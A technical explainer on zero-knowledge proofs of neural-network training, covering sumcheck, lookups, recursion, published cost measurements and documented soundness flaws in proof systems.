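Here ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, f′ is the slope of f, and η sets the size of the update. The first three rows are the *forward pass*, which makes the predictions. The two gradient rows are the *backward pass*.

The prover runs the step, commits to the matrices and proves that they satisfy each equation. The backward pass uses the same kinds of operation as the forward pass, but more of them. This small network needs two matrix products in the forward pass and three in the backward pass. In a deep network the ratio approaches one to two, as in the 6PD formula.

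A proof can check a number without repeating how the prover calculated it. For example, Adam, a common optimizer, divides a running average of each gradient by the square root of another running average. Checking a square root inside a proof takes much less computation than calculating it. For the number 50, the prover supplies 7 as the root rounded down, and proves that 7² ≤ 50 < 8².

### Checking a matrix product

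Matrix multiplication makes up nearly all the computation in training. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes about a trillion multiplications. A verifier can check a claimed answer with about 300 million, by multiplying a random vector by the claimed answer, separately multiplying the same vector by the two original matrices in turn, and comparing the results.

In this example, the prover claims that C = AB modulo 11:

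```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 2  1 |    C = | 1  7 |
    | 3  4 |        | 5  3 |        | 4  4 |
```

The ordinary product has the entries 12, 7, 26 and 15, and their remainders are the entries of C. The verifier picks the random vector r = (3, 5) and calculates, modulo 11:

Br = (11, 30) = (0, 8)

A(Br) = (16, 32) = (5, 10)

Cr = (38, 32) = (5, 10)

The last two results agree, so C passes. If the prover had changed the bottom-right entry of C from 4 to 6, Cr would have been (5, 9) and the check would have failed. The false matrix would pass only if the second number in r were 0, which happens one time in 11.

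No other false matrix is more likely to pass the check. If a row of C is wrong, the error in that row goes undetected for exactly 11 of the 121 possible vectors, so the chance of accepting a false C is at most 1/11. Ten independent checks reduce that limit to about one in 26 billion. In practice, designers draw the random numbers from a much larger set. Solberg uses one with about 2¹²⁴ members.

The prover must commit to C before learning r. A prover who knew that r would be (3, 5) could add 5 to the first entry of the bottom row and subtract 3 from the second. The row becomes (9, 1), and 9 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 32, as before. If no verifier is available to choose r, the prover calculates it from a hash of the commitments, a method called the *Fiat–Shamir transform*. The prover cannot choose r freely, because any change to C changes the hash.

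### Sumcheck

The verifier in that example saw all three matrices. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier has only commitments, and the usual tool is the *sumcheck protocol*, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan invented. As a16z crypto's *The Sum-check Protocol* explains, the protocol reduces summing a polynomial's values at a huge number of points to evaluating the polynomial at one random point.

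The prover first turns each matrix into a polynomial. If the rows and columns are numbered 0 and 1, these polynomials give the matrix entries, modulo 11:

A(x, k) = 1 + 2x + k

B(k, y) = 2 + 3k − y − ky

C(x, y) = 1 + 3x + 6y + 5xy

For instance, A(1, 0) = 3, the bottom-left entry of A. The polynomials also have values at points such as (3, 5), where the matrices have no entries. Matrix multiplication then becomes a sum over k:

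C(x, y) = A(x, 0) × B(0, y) + A(x, 1) × B(1, y)

The check goes as follows:

1. The verifier picks x = 3 and y = 5 at random. The prover opens C(3, 5) = 5 from its commitment to C.
2. The prover sends a polynomial s(k) = 1 + 5k + 9k², which should equal A(3, k) × B(k, 5). The verifier confirms that s(0) + s(1) = 1 + 4 = 5.
3. The verifier picks k = 2 at random and calculates s(2) = 47 = 3.
4. The prover opens A(3, 2) = 9 and B(2, 5) = 4. The verifier confirms that 9 × 4 = 36 = 3.

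The verifier has seen one value from each polynomial and no matrix entries. If the claimed sum in step 2 were false, the prover would have to send a false s to pass that step. Katz states in *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications* that a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. Two different quadratics can therefore agree at no more than two points, so a false s passes step 3 with probability at most 2/11.

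Larger matrices take more rounds, one for each binary digit needed to number their columns from zero. A matrix with 16,384 columns takes 14 rounds, and the chance that a false claim passes all of them is at most 28 divided by the number of values the verifier can choose from.

A deep network needs a chain of these checks. The prover makes a claim about one value of the last layer's output, and sumcheck reduces it to claims about values from the previous layer. This continues back to the committed inputs and weights. The method, called *GKR* after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, saves the prover from committing to every intermediate matrix.

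The Merkle tree used earlier to reveal a batch is not enough on its own to open a polynomial at an arbitrary point, so Solberg first extends the data with an error-correcting code and then builds the Merkle trees over the encoded data.

Sumcheck by itself doesn't hide the data or make the proof short, as ZKProof (2020) notes. To hide the data, the prover has to mask the opened values with random numbers. Sable omits this masking, so each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model completely. A developer with secret weights needs to know whether a proof hides them, because people in the cryptocurrency industry often call a proof "zero-knowledge" when it is merely short, as Allen and colleagues point out.

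### Lookup tables for everything else

Sumcheck suits addition and multiplication, but networks also use functions that are not simple polynomials, such as exponentials, rounding, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

For some functions, the prover and verifier agree on a public table of inputs and correct outputs, and the prover shows that every input-output pair it used appears in the table. The table for a function with a 16-bit input needs 65,536 rows. The prover can also use a table of permitted remainders to show that it rounded correctly.

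A popular method called *LogUp* compares two sums of fractions. Suppose the table contains 3, 5 and 7, and the prover has looked up 3, 3 and 5. The prover commits to the number of times it used each row (2, 1 and 0), and the verifier then picks a random α and checks that:

1/(α − 3) + 1/(α − 3) + 1/(α − 5) = 2/(α − 3) + 1/(α − 5) + 0/(α − 7)

If the prover had used 4, which is not in the table, the left side would include 1/(α − 4). No set of counts could then make the right side equal the left, except at a few values of α. If the table holds pairs of inputs and outputs, the prover first uses another random value to combine each pair into one number.

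The method fails if the prover can make p or more lookups, because p copies of the same false fraction add up to zero modulo p. This can happen when the prime p is small. Proving one pass of a 32-billion-parameter model over 16,384 tokens in Sable takes about 700 billion lookups, over 300 times Sable's prime. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups and counts each group separately.

### Joining the steps

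With these tools, a prover can prove one training step. A million separate proofs would take up a lot of space, and the verifier would have to check them all. *Recursion* avoids this. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the prover can prove that it has done the checking. The proof that the prover makes after step t + 1 establishes two facts:

- The prover has a valid proof that the committed weights wₜ came from w₀ in t steps.
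- The committed weights wₜ₊₁ follow from wₜ.

The verifier checks only the last proof, because each one vouches for the one before it.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, the main design for deep networks. Kaizen produces a GKR-style proof for each step of gradient descent and combines these proofs recursively. The prover has an up-to-date proof after every step, so it doesn't have to decide in advance how long to train. For VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters, the proof was 1.36 megabytes and took about a tenth of a second to check, regardless of the number of steps.

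Recursion adds work because the prover has to prove every step a verifier would perform. Checking a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens takes 4.2 million hash operations, and a recursive version would have to prove each one. Abbaszadeh and colleagues reduced this work with commitments that let the prover merge many openings into one.

Later work has extended the approach to other kinds of model. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) proves the training of a 12-million-parameter recurrent network, which reads text one character at a time and reuses the same weights at each position. It uses lookups for the nonlinear functions and Merkle trees to fold the steps together. *ZKBoost* (2026) applies proofs of training to XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. *VeriLoRA* proves single steps of LoRA fine-tuning on models with up to 13 billion parameters.

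Kaizen and SUMMER have both produced zero-knowledge proofs of the backward pass, for models with 10 million and 12 million parameters respectively. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with a million or more parameters. This could be true only of proofs about the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use, which neither system covers.

### Proving a different calculation

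Fixed-point numbers all share one scale, while each *floating-point* number stores its own, which lets a GPU represent both very large and very small numbers with similar relative precision. At a fixed scale of 256, a gradient of 0.001 rounds to zero. A larger scale would preserve the gradient but require larger integers, and the two kinds of arithmetic would still round differently.

A developer can't train a model on GPUs in the normal way and then prove a fixed-point version of the same run, because the fixed-point run would end with different weights and the proof would not apply to the released model. The two sets of weights might differ greatly, since small discrepancies grow during training.

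The developer could instead do the real training in fixed-point arithmetic. The closest evidence on how this would affect the model's predictions comes from inference, where Solberg argues that a server has to run exactly the integer calculation that it proves. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the ordinary version 86.3% of the time, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 8.3% higher. In training, the rounding errors from each step would also affect every later step.

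Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. It also replaces the model with an integer version. Solberg reports that the two versions of its 400-billion-parameter model disagreed about the next token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. FlashProve and Sable prove only the forward pass, so their use on much larger models doesn't show that training has been proved at that scale.

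### Proofs that allow for rounding

One way to remove the mismatch is to make the proof itself approximate. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) replaces the finite field with real or complex numbers. In each round, the verifier accepts the prover's polynomial if the sum is within a small tolerance of the claimed value.

In a finite field, a false polynomial either agrees with the true one at the random point or doesn't, but with real numbers it can also come close. A cheating prover who starts with a large error can therefore try to shrink it a little in each round until it falls within the tolerance. Bitan and colleagues proved limits on how likely this is to work and found an attack that comes close to one of them.

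With real numbers, the smallest error that the verifier is guaranteed to catch at least half the time can grow exponentially with the number of rounds multiplied by the polynomial's degree. The matrix with 16,384 columns needs 14 rounds of degree 2. Even if the unstated constant in the exponent were only 1, the guarantee would cover only errors at least about 2²⁸, or 270 million, times the rounding error. The prover and verifier would probably have to calculate their messages much more precisely than a GPU calculates during training.

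*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from a single sum to a whole layered calculation, as GKR does for exact arithmetic. It sets the tolerances from the inputs back to the output, so that a large error in the output stays too large to accept at every later check. The precision the proof requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The work is theoretical and covers calculations made of additions and multiplications.

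An approximate proof also establishes less than an exact one, because the verifier learns only that a result is close to the mathematically exact answer. As with proof-of-learning, a prover could use the permitted error at each step to push the weights in a direction it chooses.

### Proofs that reproduce the rounding

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to keep the proof exact and make it follow the GPU's own rules. They would use a *zkVM*, a general-purpose virtual machine that produces a proof that a program ran correctly. When a verifier challenges a training step, the prover reruns it on a GPU and gives the results to the zkVM, which checks them against hashes the prover published during training.

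Each floating-point number consists of three integers: a sign, an exponent and a string of digits. The proof can therefore express the rules for multiplying, adding and rounding as equations between integers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations.

The random-vector shortcut works only if A(Br) and (AB)r are exactly equal, and rounding after every addition breaks that equality. The proof therefore has to go through each sum one term at a time, and an entry that adds up 16,000 products needs about 1.4 million equations.

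To limit computation, the verifier would check only 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each matrix. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most about 10⁻²⁰. But a single wrong entry in a 16,000 × 16,000 matrix would have only about a 1 in 56,000 chance of being checked.

The design is a proposal that its authors have not yet built. Its equations follow the published IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic, but NVIDIA's matrix units have their own undocumented rounding rules. The proof would reject an honest result wherever the chip departs from the standard, unless somebody works out the chip's behaviour and writes separate equations for it.

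*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a method for inference that proves only a sample of the calculation. The server runs the model normally and records the inputs and outputs of each block of calculation. The prover then proves that randomly chosen blocks gave results within a known rounding error. Each check starts from the recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up from one block to the next.

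The tradeoff is a weaker claim, because at the default settings a company could skip just under half of the calculation in every response and still pass. That may be acceptable to a customer who suspects the company of substituting a cheaper model, since a substitution affects every block. The method would be poorly suited to a claim about training data, where a few poisoned documents can matter.

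### Proving the result instead of the training

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove that a model is close to the best possible one for its committed data, without proving the training steps. The method works for *convex* problems, in which training cannot get stuck in a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Fitting a logistic regression is a convex problem, but training a deep network is not.

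Part of their motivation was a weakness in proofs of the whole training process. Training uses a random seed, for example to set the starting weights or shuffle the data. A prover who can choose the seed can train a model many times, keep the run that produced the bias they want, and give a valid proof of that run. Deriving the seed from a public source of randomness would make this harder.

Liang and colleagues propose a *proof of outcome* for language models. They call it a "proof of training", but it shows only how well the committed weights score on an auditor's test:

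1. The auditor chooses what to measure and which scores are acceptable.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test questions or texts.
4. The trainer runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights produce the stated score.

Because step 2 comes before step 3, the trainer can't adjust the model to suit the test. The auditor could measure how well the model predicts text, how often it refuses dangerous requests, or how much its errors differ between two groups of people. An unusually low error on a document would suggest that the document was in the training data.

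The proof leaves out the backward pass and the optimizer, so the computation it requires doesn't depend on the length of the run. It uses the sumcheck protocol and lookup tables, and applies to an integer copy of the weights, which may score slightly differently from the released version. The experiments timed the main parts of the calculation separately.

A proof that a model scores well reveals little about how the model was trained. The proof would be just as valid if the trainer had copied the weights from a competitor, used stolen data, or used ten times the declared amount of computation. It would help a customer who cares only about what the model can do, but a regulator could not use it to tell whether the training run exceeded the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

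## What do proofs of training cost, and how large a model have they covered?

The largest neural networks for which researchers have proved complete training steps have 10 to 12 million parameters. Proofs about models with 13 billion parameters cover either the training of a small add-on or no training at all. Nobody appears to have published a zero-knowledge proof of even one pre-training step of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) list none in their November review of the field, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*.

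### Published measurements

Kaizen and zkDL prove a whole training step, including the update of every weight. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran zkDL on a *perceptron*, a plain network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VeriLoRA, originally called zkLoRA, which proves steps of LoRA fine-tuning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes another system for LoRA.

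Confidential-DPproof and VeriDP prove that the developer limited each example's effect on the gradient and added random noise during training. These steps make the training *differentially private*, meaning that the model reveals little about any one record.

| System | Model and parameters | Batch | Hardware | What it proves | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
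| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10.1 million | Not given | Not given | One training iteration | 882 s, plus 218 s for commitments | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million | Not given | Not given | One training iteration | 328 s | 9 kB | 0.006 s |
| zkDL, one step alone | Perceptron, 10 million | 64 images | One A100 | One training step | 6.2 s | 12 kB, plus 270 kB of commitments | 6.3 s |
| zkDL, 1,024 steps together | Perceptron, 10 million | 64 images | One A100 | 1,024 training steps | 0.86 s per step | 0.03 kB, plus 8.7 kB of commitments, per step | 0.19 s per step |
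| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression, 41,000 | Not given | Not given | A whole private training run | 100 hours | None, because the proof is interactive | 100 hours |
| VeriDP | Up to 11.2 million | Cost given per example | One CPU core | One private training step | 0.34–8.5 s per example | Not given | Not given |
| VeriLoRA | OPT-13B, frozen, plus small trained matrices | One example | One A100, 80 GB | One LoRA step | 249 s, plus 554 s for commitments | 233 MB of commitments | 3.7 s |
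| VeriLoRA, rerun by Xia and colleagues | 13 billion, frozen, plus small trained matrices | 2,048 tokens | One A100, 80 GB | One LoRA step | 327 s | Not given | 46.9 s |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Not given | 2,048 tokens | Two to four 80 GB GPUs | One LoRA step | 16.8–31.2 s | Target under 250 kB | Under 0.2 s |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 512 tokens | One A100, 40 GB | Forward-pass operations only | 131 s | 17–20 MiB for models of 1.1–1.5 billion | Under 0.5 s |

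The figures for Kaizen, ZKAudit and Confidential-DPproof come from a comparison by Liang and colleagues, which leaves out their batch sizes and hardware. The comparison lists Kaizen's proof as 1.63 megabytes, not 1.36, perhaps from a different version of the paper. Xia and colleagues supply the figures for VeriDP and the timings for Verifiable Fine-Tuning.

The proving times can't be compared directly, because Confidential-DPproof's 100 hours cover a whole run and Kaizen's 882 seconds cover one iteration. Parameter counts are also a poor guide to how much computation a proof covers. VGG-11 does more arithmetic per parameter than a perceptron, because it applies the same weights at many positions in an image, while a perceptron uses each weight once per image.

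The zkLLMPoT figure is a sum of times for separate operations, not the time of a single job. Liang and colleagues measured some of these times on made-up numbers and estimated the others from measured curves. Committing to the weights takes another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for a 13-billion-parameter model, but the developer does this only once per model.

The field has still moved quickly. The 2023 protocol by Garg and colleagues handled a logistic regression with about 1,000 parameters. When Liang and colleagues reran it, making the commitments took an hour and making the 350-megabyte proof took ten minutes.

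### Ten million parameters, every weight trained

In the 15 minutes that Kaizen needs for one iteration, zkDL can prove 1,024 steps of a network with about the same number of parameters. Much of zkDL's speed comes from handling many steps at once. Its proofs don't have to follow the order of training, so the prover can stack similar operations from different layers and steps and prove them together. For batches of 64 images, Sun and colleagues measured:

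- 49 seconds per step when the prover worked through the layers in order
- 6.2 seconds when it combined the layers within each step
- 1.9 seconds when it combined four steps
- 0.84 seconds when it combined 16 steps

Combining more than 16 steps saved no further proving time, because the GPU ran out of memory and had to move data in and out. The often-quoted figure of less than a second per update applies only when steps are combined. Producing a finished proof after every update would take about six seconds each time.

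Suppose a developer trains one of these small networks for 100,000 iterations. At 15 minutes each, Kaizen would need

100,000 × 15 minutes = 1.5 million minutes ≈ 2.9 years

if it proved the iterations one after another. If the 218 seconds for commitments also recur at every iteration, the total is about 3.5 years. At 0.86 seconds per step, zkDL would take about a day.

But zkDL requires more work from the verifier. At the rates in the table, checking all 100,000 steps would take more than five hours and involve about 870 megabytes of commitments. Kaizen uses recursion to combine the steps into one short proof, which the verifier checks in about an eighth of a second. A regulator with many runs to check might prefer Kaizen, although its proofs take more computation to produce.

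Proofs of private training are resource-intensive for different reasons. Confidential-DPproof requires the verifier to stay online for the full 100 hours, and its model is far smaller than the networks above. VeriDP has handled a model with 11.2 million parameters, but at its slowest rate of 8.5 seconds per example, a batch of 64 would take about nine minutes. Xia and colleagues name memory as its main limit.

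### Thirteen billion parameters, nearly all frozen

VeriLoRA's 13-billion-parameter result covers the training of only a pair of small matrices in each layer. With matrices of rank 8, a common choice, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model would have about 3.3 million trained parameters.

VeriLoRA's proof has to follow the error signal back through the layers, so it is evidence that proofs can handle backpropagation in a transformer. But it doesn't have to prove gradients for the 13 billion frozen weights, which a proof of pre-training would have to do. VeriLoRA's update rule also uses only matrix additions and multiplications, whereas Adam needs square roots and division.

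Liao and colleagues proved one training step on one example. For OPT-13B, the commitments took 554 seconds, more than twice as long as the proof itself. The researchers write that this time is spent committing to intermediate values, which change at every step. Proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 such steps would take about three days without the commitments and nine days with them.

Xia and colleagues later reran the system's public code. This was not an independent test, because Taotao Wang is an author of both papers. Proving a step on a 13-billion-parameter model took 327 seconds, roughly the same as in the original result, but verifying it took 46.9 seconds, more than 12 times the original figure.

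They also report that proving a step on a 7-billion-parameter model took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as running it normally. They quote VeriLoRA's own estimate of about 1,000 times. The higher figures are doubtful. At 2,048 tokens, proving took 253 seconds, so a ratio of 11,100 implies that an ordinary training step took only 0.023 seconds. Yet the paper's results for zkLLM, which proves only inference, imply that an ordinary forward pass on the same amount of text took 0.19 seconds. A training step includes a forward pass, so it can't be eight times faster than one.

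The researchers may have timed the ordinary step on only part of the model. If the proof also covered only part, proving a full step would take much longer than 253 seconds. There is some reason to question whether the proof covered the whole model, because zkLLM uses similar methods and needed 47.8 seconds to prove the forward pass of one of 32 layers.

The much shorter times for Verifiable Fine-Tuning say little about scale, since nobody can tell how large the model was.

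### Has anyone proved backpropagation at a million parameters?

Kaizen and zkDL can both prove full training, and both were tested on networks with about 10 million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues seem to overlook this when they describe earlier zero-knowledge systems as confined to inference or LoRA fine-tuning. But their own summary of the field lists zkDL as a proof of full training for networks with tens of millions of parameters.

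None of these systems produces a proof of the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs perform in an ordinary training run, because they all convert the model to integers first.

zkDL was probably the first to pass a million parameters. When Sun and colleagues presented it in 2023, they knew of no earlier proof of deep-learning training that could handle networks of that size.

### Savings that keep the guarantee

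Training steps have to run in order, but a prover who has saved the weights from every step can prove the steps in parallel on many machines. A thousand machines would cut the 2.9 years to about 25 hours, plus the time to combine the proofs. The total computation would stay the same. Saving the weights is manageable for a small network. Ten million parameters at four bytes each take 40 megabytes, so 100,000 copies would fill four terabytes.

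Kaizen extends its proof one iteration at a time, so a parallel version would have to merge proofs in a tree, first in pairs and then in pairs of pairs. Merging the proofs of 100,000 steps this way would take 17 rounds. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* merges the proofs of individual steps into one proof per pass through the data, with a target size of under three megabytes.

Proving takes less time per token on longer inputs, because some steps take about the same time whatever the input length. In the VeriLoRA tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, opening the commitments to the frozen weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048. Total proving time per token fell from 0.59 seconds with 64 tokens to 0.12 seconds with 2,048.

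Faster hardware has helped less than the headline numbers suggest. GPUs for AI are designed for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 designs for speeding up proofs, some of which make a single operation hundreds or thousands of times faster. But if an operation takes up a fraction f of the proving time and becomes s times faster, the whole proof becomes faster by a factor of only

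1 / (1 − f + f/s)

One design, Chimera, made sumcheck 7.96 times faster but the whole proof at most 1.64 times faster. That means sumcheck had taken about 45% of the proof's time, so even if it had taken no time at all, the proof would have been only 1.8 times faster.

The operation that takes the most proving time also varies from case to case. For the 7-billion-parameter model, opening commitments took 47% of VeriLoRA's proving time with 64 tokens and 26% with 2,048. Only three of the 20 designs had been tried on neural networks, and those networks were all image classifiers. Software changes can also cancel each other out. When Xia and colleagues made four successive changes to zkLLM, the proving time fell only from 29.1 seconds to 29.0.

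Insufficient memory can prevent a proof from running. Proving the LoRA step for the 13-billion-parameter model used 56 gigabytes at its peak, so it would not fit on a 40-gigabyte GPU.

Redesigning protocols looks more promising than speeding up their existing operations. Combining layers and training steps made zkDL more than 50 times faster without changing what it proves about training. For decision trees, normal training builds each tree from the top down and needs the previous tree's predictions before starting the next. *ZKBoost* instead starts its proof from the finished trees, checks each one from the bottom up, and can check many at once. In a comparison on a simpler kind of model, it was three to six times faster than an earlier system. It also hid the shape of the trees and closed gaps that would have let a prover cheat.

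### Savings that change the guarantee

A developer can also save money by proving less. Proving a random 1% of the steps would cut Kaizen's proving time from 2.9 years to about ten days, but a single poisoned step would then have a 99% chance of going unchecked. zkLLMPoT proves only the finished model's test score, so it avoids proving any training steps but provides no evidence about them. A proof of LoRA fine-tuning does not show where the frozen model came from. Switching to integer arithmetic keeps the guarantee only if the developer actually trains the model in integers.

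Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, consider proofs of every training step too slow, citing zkDL's speed as an example. Their system instead records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and reruns randomly chosen steps. It lengthened training by at most 19% on a language model with two billion parameters, about 200 times as many as zkDL's network. The verifier gets a chance of catching false steps rather than a proof that every step was correct. That chance depends on how many steps are false and how much the prover reruns.

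## How can a cryptographic proof of training fail?

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on a chip's secret key, but it can fail if the mathematics behind it turns out to be easier to break than expected. It can also fail because programmers left out a check, which has happened far more often.

### What the mathematics assumes

Proof families differ mainly in how the prover makes commitments. Some, including Sable, use only hash functions, so a cheating prover would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

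Others use *elliptic curves*, sets of points that can be added together. Adding a point G to itself m times is easy, but nobody has published a practical way to recover m from the result on an ordinary computer. A common commitment to a number m, with a random number r to hide it, uses two points G and H:

C = mG + rH

If a prover knew a number x with H = xG, it could claim that C contained any other number m′, by replacing r with r + (m − m′)/x.

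A *pairing* is an operation on certain curves that lets the verifier check products of hidden numbers. Proofs that use pairings are very short, but they usually need a *trusted setup*, in which someone chooses a secret number τ, publishes the curve points G, τG, τ²G and so on, and destroys τ. Anyone who kept τ could forge proofs. Projects usually combine secrets from many people to make τ, so a forger would need all of them to cooperate.

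| Proof family | What a forger must do | Trusted setup | Safe from quantum computers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARKs and Sable | Break a hash function | None | Probably |
| zkDL, and halo2 in its original form | Solve the elliptic-curve problem | None | No |
| PLONK in its usual form | Solve it, or learn τ | One for many programs | No |
| Groth16 | Solve it, or learn the setup secrets | A new one for each program | No |

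A large quantum computer could solve the elliptic-curve problem, and Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* estimates that doing so would take fewer resources than experts had thought. Such a computer would speed up attacks on hash functions much less, and designers can compensate by using longer hashes.

If the verifier received a proof before such a computer existed, that proof would still be good evidence. The commitment above would also still hide m, because every possible m matches C for some value of r.

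### The attack on Fiat–Shamir

Most of these proofs use the Fiat–Shamir transform, which takes their random numbers from a hash. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed how to prove false statements in a GKR-style system that uses the transform, whichever hash function the designers choose.

Researchers have written programs that calculate the hash themselves. Such a program can work out the "random" point at which the verifier will test its output, and then produce a wrong output that matches the right one at that point.

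Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, called the result exciting in theory but did not expect it to lead to practical attacks, because the programs are contrived. An ordinary training step has no reason to calculate the proof's hash. Recursive proofs do, however, and a developer who writes the training code could try to hide the attack in that code. A verifier can reduce the risk by inspecting the program or choosing it themselves.

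### A missing equation

Fixed-point training constantly divides by the scale. To prove that 50 divided by 8 is 6 with remainder 2, the prover shows that 50 = 8 × 6 + 2 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 7. If the programmer forgets to enforce the second condition, the prover can claim a false quotient such as 0, since 50 = 8 × 0 + 50 is also true. In a proof of training, this could let the prover choose a false value for a weight.

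Programmers also have a reason to remove such checks, which slow down proving. In *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that redundant checks made up as much as 48.7% of the equations in proofs of inference. Their tool removed an average of 25.5% of the equations and cut proving time by a third.

Removing checks one by one is risky because a check may be redundant only while another remains. Suppose a proof requires that x + y = 10 and that both numbers lie between 0 and 10. Either range check can be removed safely, but if both are removed, x could be 50 and y could be −40. The tool therefore removes a check only if that check still follows from the equations that remain.

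Widely used systems have had missing equations. In June 2025, RISC Zero, which makes a zkVM, fixed a missing equation that affected every instruction with two inputs and one output, according to L2BEAT, a site that monitors blockchain projects. HackenProof's *Circuit Breaker* explains that a prover could make the zkVM confuse the two inputs. A prover could have "proved", for instance, that 20 divided by 5 is 1.

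The cryptocurrency Zcash had a similar flaw in Orchard, a system for hidden payments. Expert reviewers missed the flaw for four years until the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 found it, as Tech Times' *Why is Crypto Crashing* (2026) reported in June. An attacker could have created unlimited coins inside Orchard.

### A number left out of the hash

Fiat–Shamir protects the verifier only if the prover's claims go into the hash before the random number comes out. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes six proof systems whose programmers had left something out. In the simplest case, the verifier's check comes down to

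a + bx = 0

where the hash has already fixed a and b, and the prover can still choose x. The prover sets x = −a/b and passes. OtterSec showed that such flaws would let a prover "prove" a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians proved in the 1990s.

Each repair took one or two lines of code. OtterSec says the mistake recurs partly because academic papers usually describe a live verifier and leave programmers to decide what to hash. Different parts of a system may also each rely on another part to do the hashing, and every hash adds to the proving time. Ordinary tests don't catch the mistake because they use an honest prover.

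The same kind of mistake later appeared in the proof system behind Starknet, a blockchain network holding about $400 million. Sun (2026), in *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet’s zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor*, reports that auditors had checked the system in July 2025, when the hash still included the relevant value. Programmers left it out when they reorganized the code in June 2026, and an AI auditor soon found the flaw and forged a proof. Only an authorized prover could have exploited the flaw on Starknet, but a developer proving its own training run would be in the same position.

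### When the proved program is wrong

A zkVM can work correctly and still prove that a faulty program ran. Programs often ask the prover for a value that is easier to check than to calculate, such as the square root in the Adam optimizer. If the program doesn't check the value properly, the prover can supply a false one.

*AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes such an error in a library for the zkVM OpenVM, whose own proof system was sound. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) reports another in Miden that could have let a malicious prover forge signatures and steal funds.

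Mistakes in prover code can let someone produce a proof of a false claim. In 2026, Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it had an efficient quantum circuit for breaking elliptic-curve keys. Two weeks later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a proof of an even better circuit. Trail of Bits had no such circuit and had exploited mistakes in Google's prover code. Google fixed the mistakes, and its scientific claims still stand. A program that counts the computation in a training run could contain similar mistakes.

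### Finding and fixing the flaws

New flaws keep turning up in established systems. Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* covers a flaw in version 3 of SP1, a zkVM made by Succinct. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-40323* (2026) and EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026) describe two more in version 6. The first was in the code for recursive proofs, which a long training run would probably need. A verifier flaw also affected Scroll, a blockchain network, though EconoTimes' *Scroll Says 748 Finalizations During Vulnerability Period Used Regular Proofs* (2026) reports that the company says nobody exploited it.

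| System | Flaw | Reported or disclosed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISC Zero | Missing equation | June 2025 | Version 2.1.0, June 2025 |
| Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M and Binius64 | Value left out of the hash | September to December 2025 | Within a week each |
| Expander | Value left out of the hash | November 2025 | January 2026 |
| Ceno | Value left out of the hash | November 2025 | March 2026 |
| SP1 6.0.0 to 6.0.2 | Recursive verifier accepted inconsistent data | April 2026 | Version 6.1.0 |
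| Starknet | Value left out of the hash | 5 June 2026 | Shortly afterwards |
| OpenVM library | Unchecked value from the prover | July 2026 | Version 1.6.0 |
| SP1 6.0.0 to 6.8.0 | Verifier accepted data with the wrong dimensions | October 2026 | Version 6.8.1 |
| Scroll | Verifier flaw | 3 November 2026 | 10 November 2026 |

These repairs were much easier than fixing a processor. Intel can't change the memory encryption in chips it has already sold, but anyone who verifies proofs can update their own software without waiting for the prover. Many proof systems are also open source, so outsiders can look for mistakes without buying equipment or guessing how a secret design works.

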